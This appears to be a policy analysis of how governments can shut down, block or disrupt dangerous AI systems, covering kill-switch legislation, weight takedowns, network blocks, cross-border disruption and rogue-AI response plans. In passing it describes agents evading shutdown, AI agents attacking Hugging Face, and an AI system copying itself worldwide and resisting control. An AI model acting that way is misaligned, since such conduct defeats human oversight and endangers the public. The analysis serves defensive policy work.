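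Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, said the proposed shutdown power would help if someone was using British data centres for cyberattacks or developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But the proposal's wording covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would apparently not cover an attacker who rented servers in London for private use, or a developer with an unreleased model.

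The Commons passed the Bill in June without Sobel's clause. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net". UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* amendment list shows that he and Baroness Kidron had also put down an amendment to test whether the Bill's rules for digital services covered generative AI.

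The British government opposed a shutdown power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (reprinted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, agreed that a shutdown power would do little to protect people in Britain from systems built in the United States.

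The government's answer is a good argument against relying on an access cut-off, but a weaker one against a power to shut down machines in Britain, because turning those machines off does stop whatever they are doing. However, few dangerous foreign models are likely to run only in Britain. An operator with servers in Ireland could redirect its traffic there within minutes, and the shutdown would mostly hurt British customers who shared the data centre. The power would be most useful against an attack from British servers, but Sobel's wording may not cover such an attack.

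Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem, because foreign governments and companies can switch off services that Britain depends on. He wants the government to buy more British technology. Civo sells such technology and could benefit, but the June order against Anthropic showed that the risk he describes is real.

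A week before rejecting the shutdown clause, ministers were considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations will set out the details, after consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

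That amendment may reach further abroad than Sobel's. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise them if they refused. If a British energy company used an open-weight model, she writes, the foreign developer could count as its "critical supplier". Smith opposes the clause and worries that developers will hold back releases. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. Even if she is right about the clause's reach, Britain would have the same trouble collecting a penalty from a developer with no British assets as Ofcom has had with 4chan.

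On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill. MPs rejected a Conservative-backed addition to one of them by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). It is unclear whether the Bill had become law by early December, but the shutdown power had little chance of being included without the government's support.

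### Emergency orders to infrastructure companies

Perez proposes a broader measure, giving governments emergency authority to order companies at the "infrastructure layer" to interrupt an AI system. He argues that several companies may share control of an agent, and that a capable agent may work around an attempt to stop it. A company that controls the machines can cut their power or network connection even if the developer and the agent don't cooperate.

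A power to cut off cloud hosting and downloads of model weights would fill a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. The main danger is collateral damage. A data centre that runs a dangerous agent may also store a hospital's patient records, so an order should normally name particular accounts or machines, not a whole building. Officials can only do that if they know where the agent is running. Perez accepts that some attempts to stop an agent will still fail, and would require safeguards for that case too.

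Like the British clause, an emergency order binds only companies within the state's reach. The United States would gain the most from such a law, because American companies run the largest clouds. Vietnam or Portugal could use one against local data centres, but would have to ask the US government for help with the rest.

### How weights spread

Cloud companies can do less to contain a model once its developer has published the weights. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same family as Kimi 2.7. It has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and the files take up roughly 600 gigabytes. Over a 10-gigabit connection, which many companies have, the download takes eight minutes if the host can send the files that fast. It takes 80 minutes at one gigabit and about 13 hours on a 100-megabit home connection.

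Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. Other people then made exact copies, as well as fine-tuned versions with extra training for a particular purpose. Unsloth, an American start-up, published compressed versions that store each number less precisely. The smallest was about 240 gigabytes.

Companies also sold access to the model from their own servers. Amazon added Kimi K2.5 to its cloud service within weeks. In March the American company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi in the announcement. A user found Kimi's name in the software's traffic, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from K2.5. A regulator listing services to close could easily have missed Composer 2.

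Modified versions of a model can soon spread more widely than the original. Within about a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hugging Face users had uploaded more than 500 modified versions. People had downloaded these 2.5 million times, around five times as often as the original weights.

### What a takedown achieves

Hugging Face is an American company, so an American court can order it to remove a model from its site. The site can find exact duplicates quickly by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint, so the site then has to rely on the uploader's description, which often names the original model but doesn't have to. The US government would also face legal challenges, since weights may count as protected speech. If the government relies on sanctions law, weights probably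 fall under the exemption for informational materials.

Takedowns have failed even when the developer wanted them. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already made copies, and some put them back on Hugging Face. A year earlier Meta had shared its LLaMA models only with approved researchers, but someone posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to each other. Meta had some copies removed from websites, but the torrent had no central host that Meta could ask to delete it.

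A takedown in the first hour could still make a difference with a model as large as K2.5. Companies and laboratories with fast connections would hold most of the complete copies. The host's logs might identify many of them, and the government could ask them to delete the files. After a few days, a takedown mostly makes the model harder for newcomers to find, and it may push them towards unofficial copies that somebody has tampered with.

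Governments are unlikely to act that early. Commerce acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, which was unusually fast. In three days, someone with the home connection described above could download K2.5 five times.

Maldonado therefore thinks the best time to evaluate an open-weight model is before the developer publishes it. That makes sense for domestic developers, but only China can require the test for a Chinese model, and other governments will usually first see the weights when the public does.

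Ordering Hugging Face to remove a model's weights would not remove the copy on ModelScope. The United States could ask its internet providers to block that site, but people in other countries could still use it and share what they had downloaded.

### Does a model's size contain it?

Some people argue that the largest open-weight models are fairly safe to publish because few can run them. An ordinary laptop cannot hold K2.5, and running the original version at a useful speed requires a server that has about eight high-end AI chips and costs several hundred thousand dollars.

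But people can rent a server instead of buying one, and in early 2026 a suitable one rented for roughly $30 to $40 an hour. A criminal group that makes millions from ransomware could easily afford that for weeks. Compressing the model reduces the hardware needed. Unsloth estimated that its smallest version of K2.5 would run on a desktop computer with a single good graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, producing about ten tokens, or perhaps seven words, a second. But heavy compression makes a model less accurate, which matters in long tasks such as breaking into a network, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

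A model's size limits the scale of an attack much more than it limits access to the model. A desktop that writes seven words a second can support one slow agent. If one rented server could run 50 agents, an attacker would need 14 servers to match the 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for about $500 an hour. A serious criminal group could afford this, but it would need an account with a cloud company, which can notice the activity and close the account. Identity checks on cloud customers would therefore help contain open-weight models too, especially if the checks covered customers who run finished models as well as those who train new ones.

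Model size also becomes less of an obstacle over time, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. When DeepSeek released R1, it published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which could run on a laptop. These were considerably weaker than R1, but a model that needs a server this year may have a desktop equivalent within a year or two.

### What a state can still do

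Ordering large domestic companies to stop serving the model is probably the most useful step left. Most people who use a model like K2.5 get it through Amazon, a smaller hosting company or a product such as Composer 2, rather than running it themselves. A few dozen orders could close most of the American services and shut down the copies on those companies' servers. This would remove the model from many ordinary products and make casual misuse harder, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker, who can rent machines abroad.

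Closing these services removes a means of oversight, because the hosting companies can watch for abuse, add filters and suspend customers. If a government closes every supervised service for an open-weight model, the people who still want it will run it where nobody is watching. Maldonado makes a related point about American hosted models, warning that restrictions push users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off. It may be better to let the large hosts continue under conditions, such as checking customers' identities and blocking hacking requests, unless the model is dangerous in ordinary use.

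Governments can also issue a public warning that includes hashes of the known model files, so that companies can search their own machines and delete copies that employees have downloaded. The warning would also alert criminals to the model, so it makes more sense once the danger is public.

The remaining measures are defensive. If an open-weight model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, the authorities can run it themselves to find those flaws in hospital and power-company systems and get them fixed before attackers find them. They don't need the developer's permission, because they can download the weights too.

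## Blocking access at the network level

When a dangerous model runs on servers that a state cannot reach, the state can order its own internet providers to stop carrying traffic to it. Providers are local companies that need to stay on good terms with their government. When Brazil ordered them to block the social network X, it was failing to load by the next morning. Such a block cuts off access to the model but does not stop it from running.

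### Three ways to block a service

The quickest and cheapest way to block a service is by its domain name. Before a phone can open a chatbot's website, it must look up the site's numerical address, normally on a server that the internet provider runs. The provider can set that server in minutes to return a false address or none. Other websites are unaffected unless they share the blocked domain. But users can bypass the block in about a minute by switching to another company's free lookup server, and some browsers use one automatically.

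Providers can instead drop all traffic to the service's numerical address, so that users can't get around the block by changing their lookup server. This is also quick, but many unrelated websites often share one address. In 2013 Australia's financial regulator tried to block a fraud site this way and cut off about 1,200 others. The operator can also move to new addresses. When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, the app kept moving between Amazon's and Google's clouds. Russia blocked more than 15 million addresses, broke many other services and gave up two years later with Telegram still working.

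The third method is to inspect each connection as it starts. The contents are encrypted, but the user's device usually sends the site's name in readable form first. Equipment on the provider's network can read the name and break the connection. This can block one site without blocking others at the same address, but installing the equipment on every large network is expensive and can take months or years. A newer standard encrypts the site's name too, though many sites don't use it yet.

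A VPN gets around all three because the provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN company. China and Russia also try to detect and block VPNs, with some success, but businesses use the same technology for remote work.

### How many people get round a block

Most people don't seem to bother getting around blocks. The economists Danaher, Smith and Telang found that after British internet providers blocked 53 piracy sites in late 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90%, and users did not simply move to piracy sites that were still open.

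People make more effort to get around a block when they badly want the content. In July 2025 pornography sites began checking British users' ages, and users can avoid these checks with a VPN. Ofcom estimated that daily VPN use in Britain rose from about 650,000 people to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. By contrast, in an experiment in Beijing, Chen and Yang gave university students a free tool for getting past China's blocks. Nearly half never used it, and those who did hardly ever read foreign news unless the researchers encouraged them to.

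None of these studies is about chatbots. They suggest that a block would keep most casual users away from a foreign model, particularly if a similar model was still available, but would not stop someone who wanted the blocked one for a crime.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that the Paris group AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", about 2% of whom appeared to be minors. X first limited the image tool to paying users, which did little to satisfy its critics.

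Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia followed on Sunday (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards. The companies mostly responded by pointing to their system for users to report images, which the regulator called "insufficient to prevent harm" (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines acted on 16 January, and its telecoms regulator had Grok blocked nationwide within 24 hours of the government's request (Manila Bulletin, 2026, *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI*).

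The blocks were technically weak. Grok has its own website and app, but it also answers people inside X, which none of the three countries blocked. An internet provider cannot block Grok on X without blocking the rest of X, because it cannot see inside an encrypted connection. The *Guardian* found Grok's account on X still replying to users in Malaysia days after the ban. People could also reach the blocked website by using a VPN or switching to a different DNS server.

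X could be much more precise. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would geoblock the creation of such images wherever they were illegal. It also made promises to each of the three governments:

| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, with conditions | A letter listing technical safeguards, limits on some features and a plan for handling incidents |
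| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Extra safeguards, which X confirmed after a meeting on 21 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | To disable image-manipulation tools and exclude pornography |

The Philippine cybercrime agency said it had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia was more cautious. Its ministry would keep testing Grok and might block it again, according to Werner's *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance* (2026). Two days after Indonesia restored access, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) described a test by nine Reuters reporters. Grok still made sexualized images for them, even when they told it that the subjects had not consented.

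### Did the blocks change X's behaviour?

X announced its main restrictions four days after the first block, but it was also under pressure from authorities in larger markets. Ofcom (2026) had contacted the company on 5 January and given it until the 9th to explain itself. On the 12th it opened a formal investigation that could end in a large fine. The European Commission had sharply criticised xAI, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the same day that X announced its restrictions.

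Early reports of the change also suggest a link to Europe. *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 14 January that the change was understood to affect users in the EU and Britain. The Philippine block came two days later, so it cannot have caused the change.

The Asian blocks may have added to the pressure, but X would probably have restricted Grok without them. The blocks are more likely to have prompted the later promises, which X and xAI made directly to the governments that had blocked Grok. xAI's promise to the Philippines was also broader than X's general announcement, though that matters only if xAI kept it.

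As in Brazil and South Korea, the company could keep its service running by agreeing to the governments' requests, an option it would not have under a shutdown order.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced a block on DeepSeek but had no power over internet providers. On 28 January 2025 it had asked DeepSeek how the company used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that European data-protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores.

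On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English and the lack of an EU representative. Disobeying the order is a crime in Italy, but DeepSeek's staff were in China and its website remained accessible.

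The Garante's press release said that it "blocks" DeepSeek, but the order bound only DeepSeek, as Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante later wrote to an association of smaller internet providers to point out the offence, but it could not demand a block because no Italian law gave it that power in privacy cases. The association said it was open to talks but did not block DeepSeek. Specific laws do require Italian providers to block illegal betting sites and pirated football.

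DeepSeek did cooperate with another Italian authority that asked for less. The competition regulator opened an investigation in June 2025 into whether the company warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. The regulator closed the case around the new year after DeepSeek made binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026).

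### How Britain can block a service

Britain has the legal power the Garante lacked, but Ofcom must ask a court to use it. The Online Safety Act provides for two kinds of order. A service restriction order makes other companies withdraw payment services, advertising or search results from a website. An access restriction order makes internet providers or app stores impede British users' access to the site.

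To get a court order under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 144* (2023), Ofcom must show that the provider has broken an enforceable duty and is still doing so. Normally the provider must also have ignored Ofcom's final decision, or be likely to. If the risk of harm is serious enough, Ofcom can go to court before making any decision, and can ask for an order without warning the provider.

*Online Safety Act 2023, Section 146* (2023) sets further conditions for an access restriction order. A judge can grant the order only if cutting off payments and advertising has failed to prevent significant harm, or is unlikely to prevent it. The judge must find that blocking the site is proportionate to the risk, and must consider the rights of the website's operator, the internet provider and the site's British users. The order must have an end date and, as far as possible, avoid affecting other websites.

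The court can also make an interim order while Ofcom is still investigating, but Griffiths says Ofcom needs nearly as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. He suggests that reasonable suspicion of a breach should be enough in urgent cases. As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have obtained a blocking order of either kind.

Many AI systems also fall outside the Act. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The lawyer Graham Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that ministers now have the power to extend the Act to illegal content that AI generates. Even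 then, a law about harmful content would probably not cover a model that breaks into hospital networks by itself.

### The suicide forum

Ofcom came closest to a court order in its first investigation under the Act, opened on 9 April 2025 into an American-based suicide forum that campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. The forum at first claimed that British law did not apply to it. On 1 July it geoblocked Britain but showed British visitors a message promoting ways round the block. The forum removed the message after Ofcom objected.

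In November the charity Samaritans found a copy of the forum at another domain name that was open to British users, and the forum took it down. Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 27 February 2026 and a final one on 13 May, 13 months after opening the case. Ofcom (2026) fined the forum £950,000, gave it ten working days to comply and began preparing a court application. By then the remaining gap was that registered British users could still log in without a VPN.

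The forum closed that gap, and on 20 July Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal routes left. The illegal material was still on the site and the fine was unpaid, but the geoblock now kept out most British users, so Ofcom could no longer show a continuing failure. A very small number of existing members could still get in without a VPN, for technical reasons that did not seem to be the forum's doing. Ofcom had considered asking for an order that would take effect if the geoblock came down, but found that the Act did not allow one. *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that campaigners condemned the outcome.

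A court order might not have kept out many more people, since a VPN also defeats a block by internet providers. But Britain doesn't control how long the forum's geoblock lasts. The forum can lift it at any time, and Ofcom would then have to notice, gather evidence and apply to a court while people used the site. A foreign AI developer could likewise geoblock Britain just before a hearing and return some months later under another name.

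Griffiths proposes to fix this by letting courts make pre-emptive orders against sites that have geoblocked Britain but could easily return. He also wants clarification that an order can expand to cover copies of a site without a new hearing. A pre-emptive order would burden users very little, because it would have no effect while the geoblock stayed in place.

A reliable geoblock gives Britain most of the protection it needs from a service that harms the people who visit it. But an AI developer could geoblock every British user while its agents kept hacking into British hospitals' computer systems.

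### Attacks from abroad

An agent's attack traffic doesn't pass through its developer's website, so internet providers would have to block the machines the agent works from. The agent can easily switch machines, or relay its traffic through other companies' services, as OpenAI's agents did. An attacker can also rent machines from the same cloud providers that hospitals use for their records, so blocking those providers' addresses could do more damage than the attack.

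Blocking all traffic from one country doesn't help much either. Criminals rent access to hijacked home computers, which make an attack look like ordinary local traffic. One such network, 911 S5, had used more than 19 million IP addresses in nearly 200 countries by the time American prosecutors broke it up in 2024. Over 600,000 of them were in the United States.

A block can help when malicious software inside the country depends on a hosted model abroad. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program called LameHug, which requested commands from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and ran them on the infected computer. Cutting the connection to the model would have stopped new commands. But LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face, so a national block would have cut off every Ukrainian developer who used that site. A hospital could more sensibly block Hugging Face on its own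 network, where few people would need it.

### Free expression

The main objection to blocking is that it also removes a great deal of lawful speech. Most people who used Grok in Indonesia, for example, were presumably not using it to undress people in photos. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey after a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites, a free service for building web pages, because one page insulted the country's founder, Atatürk. A student had lost access to his own academic site, and the judges found that this violated his freedom of expression.

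Blocks can also cause diplomatic trouble. Musk called the British government "fascist" the weekend before Ofcom opened its investigation into X. When the investigation began, Nolan (2026) wrote in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* that it risked starting a free-speech dispute with the United States. Ofcom describes blocking as a significant intervention that it is unlikely to use routinely.

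Defenders of blocking can reply that it doesn't have to be broad or permanent. Britain's law requires an end date, protects other websites and requires a judge to consider the users. These safeguards resolve much of the objection for a site that exists mainly to do harm. They work less well for a general chatbot, because an internet provider can't block its hacking advice without also blocking its homework help.

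The safeguards also take time. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok by administrative decision and lifted the blocks within about three weeks, while Ofcom spent 15 months on the suicide forum without reaching a court. A law could let a regulator block a service at once in an emergency and require it to justify the block to a judge within a few days. People would lose the chatbot for those days even if the regulator was wrong. That seems acceptable when lives are at risk, but not when officials merely dislike what it says.

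## Disrupting a system abroad without consent

Suppose a company abroad runs an AI model in its own guarded data centre, and the model's agents are attacking hospitals in France. Surgeons have postponed operations and several patients have died. The company won't stop the model, and its government denies responsibility and refuses to help. French internet providers have blocked the company's website, but the agents don't use it. France can still try to disrupt the company's machines without the host country's consent, or protect the hospitals well enough that the attacks fail.

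### How police take down criminal networks

Police already interfere with computers across borders when they go after botnets such as Emotet, which are networks of hacked computers. The hacked computers often get their instructions through domain names, many ending in .com. An American company, Verisign, keeps the register of .com names, so a US court can order it to hand over a name even if the owner lives in Russia. The hacked computers then contact a police server, which sends them nothing harmful.

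Police can also delete the criminals' software. In August 2023 the FBI and six European countries took control of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, and used it to send the computers a program that removed the malware. About 200,000 of the computers were in the United States. The rest were in countries where an American warrant has no legal force, but no government seems to have complained, presumably because the operation left people's computers safer. Police made no arrests, and by December criminals were spreading Qakbot again.

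A larger campaign, Operation Endgame, took about two years to prepare. Ten countries have worked on it since 2022, according to Eurojust. In May 2024 they took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domain names and arrested four people in Ukraine and Armenia, Fortune (2024) reported. A year later they had to target new versions of the malware and successor groups, according to BornCity's *Operations Endgame, DanaBot-Net and Raptor disrupt infrastructure for ransomware attacks and more*. Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* lists Qakbot among the targets, along with TrickBot, which Microsoft had attacked in 2020.

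The malware keeps coming back after takedowns. In June 2026, Operation Endgame hit StealC, a program that steals passwords (Paganini, 2026, *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame*). In November it had to hit StealC again, in an action against three kinds of malware that took 235 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*).

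Police can carry out some disruption without the cooperation of the criminals' home state. On 31 August 2026 the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted Sality, a botnet that had once controlled up to a million machines. Its computers passed orders directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize (*Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*, describes the network as Russia-based and 23 years old. The authorities seized its American domain names and disconnected infected computers from the network, but as of early December it was too soon to know how much of the botnet would return.

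### Why a guarded data centre is harder

A botnet runs on hacked computers whose owners want the malware gone, and its control servers usually belong to hosting companies that obey court orders. The company attacking French hospitals, by contrast, owns its machines. Seizing its domain names would inconvenience its customers but leave the agents running. Police in friendly countries could seize any machines the agents rent there, but this would interrupt the attacks only until the agents rented more.

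To stop the model itself, France would have to break into the company's network or damage its data centre. That is work for intelligence agencies or armed forces, and the company's engineers would try to undo it.

On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a private company in St Petersburg that had spread propaganda under false American identities. The Russian government denied any link to the company. The disruption lasted a day or two, long enough to cover the vote.

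Better-protected sites take much longer to disrupt. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel almost certainly wrote, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009 and 2010. It took years to prepare, and Iran replaced most of the machines within about a year. The program also spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to the plant.

### What international law allows

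The International Court of Justice dealt with a comparable problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy cleared the mines without Albania's permission. In 1949 the judges held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. They wrote that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. But they also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing the mines.

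France could end up in Britain's position. The company's attacks count as acts of its government only if the government instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. If France can't prove that, it can still accuse the government of knowingly tolerating the attacks. It should first send the government enough evidence to rule out a claim of ignorance. France, Germany and Japan think states have a binding duty to prevent such harm in cyberspace, but Britain and Israel doubt that such a specific rule exists yet.

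States also disagree about whether hacking that causes no physical damage violates sovereignty. Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and that breaching it does not in itself violate international law. France and the African Union take a much stricter view of unauthorised intrusions, while Germany accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule but would ignore minor effects. France would therefore need a legal excuse, by its own standards, to suspend the model remotely, whereas Britain could argue that it needed none.

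Even Britain accepts the rule of non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. Suspending one company's model to stop a crime probably doesn't break this rule, because no government is free to allow attacks on French hospitals. But keeping the model off until the host government changed its AI policy might break it.

France could first try to justify the disruption as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking its obligations. The conditions are usually taken from articles that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. The host state itself must have broken a duty, so this excuse depends on the disputed duty to prevent harm unless France can show that the government controlled the company. France must call on the host to comply, and normally give notice and offer talks, though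 it can act urgently to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate, involve no force and end when the host complies. It should also be reversible where possible, so France could suspend the model but should avoid erasing it. If France blames the wrong country, its countermeasure is unlawful, even if the mistake was honest.

A state can plead necessity even if no one has broken a duty, which makes the plea useful when responsibility is unclear. France would have to show that disrupting the model was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Patients' lives would surely count as an essential interest. But the plea fails if disconnecting the hospitals from the internet would also protect the patients, even if disconnection is expensive. It also fails if the disruption would seriously damage an essential interest of the host, for example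 because its own hospitals use the same data centre.

Self-defence is the only one of these grounds that allows France to use force, such as bombing the data centre. Under the UN Charter, self-defence requires an "armed attack", and many governments accept that a cyberattack can be one if its effects are as serious as those of a conventional attack. Switching off life support in several hospitals would probably count, but scrambling appointment records probably wouldn't.

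Proving that a cyberattack caused a death can be hard. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to divert to another city, but German prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her.

Because the attacker is a private company, France would also have to argue that a victim may use force in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop an attack. The United States used this argument when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014, but Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to the argument. In this scenario, a temporary countermeasure looks easier to defend than a strike, though it could still be disputed.

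### Threatening sabotage in advance

A state can also threaten to sabotage an AI project before it produces anything dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, then attack its computers openly, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If rival powers all know this, they may hold back from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and sparing data centres that only serve ordinary consumers.

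A common objection is that governments can't see well enough what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because it relied more on clever methods than on large numbers of chips. A government that counts chips could miss the next such advance, or attack a rival that was only building a national cloud service. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint and resilience instead.

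*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI companies learn to keep hackers out, missiles will be the only way left to threaten them, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They also think a vague threat can work. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that a determined rival would carry on regardless by arguing that it would have to spend time and money protecting its project from sabotage.

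The first reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a policy of sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe sabotage as self-defence, which goes well beyond current law, since building a powerful AI system is not an armed attack. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger.

The idea was designed for huge projects that satellites can see. It fits the hospital case poorly because a model that is good enough at hacking may need only a few servers. France could still threaten the host government with disruption unless it stopped the attacks, which is roughly how countermeasures are supposed to work.

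### When a system has spread around the world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines a far worse emergency, in which an AI system outside anyone's control has copied itself around the world and threatens humanity or the US government. It covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and worldwide.

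| Option | Why it might fail | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Buildings weaken the pulse; covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions | Ruined power grids; other nuclear states might think they were under attack and strike back |
| Shutting down the internet | It has no central switch, and many of its main carriers are outside the United States | Severe damage to finance, emergency services and the effort against the AI itself |
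| Specialised AI that hunts the system or uses up its computing power | Nobody has built it; controls that keep it safe might make it too weak | It could get out of control too |

The most practical way to disrupt the internet would be to switch off the top level of the domain name system, because nine of the twelve organisations that run it are American. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses instead. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, though it is highly speculative. He concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

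None of this would make sense against the company attacking French hospitals. Vermeer notes that if the authorities know where a system is running, they would do better to cut power to the data centre. The host government could easily do this, but it has refused.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into classes by how much infrastructure they shut down. Class 0 is limited to a single data centre. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down power and industrial production and accepts catastrophic harm to prevent something worse, so he would reserve it for cases where people are about to lose control permanently.

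He also separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, he wants automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like the rules that pause stock trading when prices crash. If a system resists, he says officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

On this scale, stopping the model in the hospital case would be Class 0, the mildest response. But the scale measures damage to infrastructure and leaves out geopolitics. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that stopping a system that has spread may require coordination between countries or violations of their sovereignty. Even cutting the power to one building, a small matter for a country's own government, could be an act of war if an outsider did it.

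### Defending the hospitals

France doesn't need anyone's permission to protect its own hospitals. It can disconnect the systems under attack, fix the flaws the agents are using and cancel stolen passwords, much as Hugging Face did.

Hospitals are harder to defend than technology companies. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's health service, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that some essential systems go unpatched for years because they have to run continuously or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

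Disconnecting systems also harms patients. Ireland's health service shut down its whole network after a ransomware attack in May 2021. Staff went back to paper, hospitals cancelled appointments, and full recovery took about four months.

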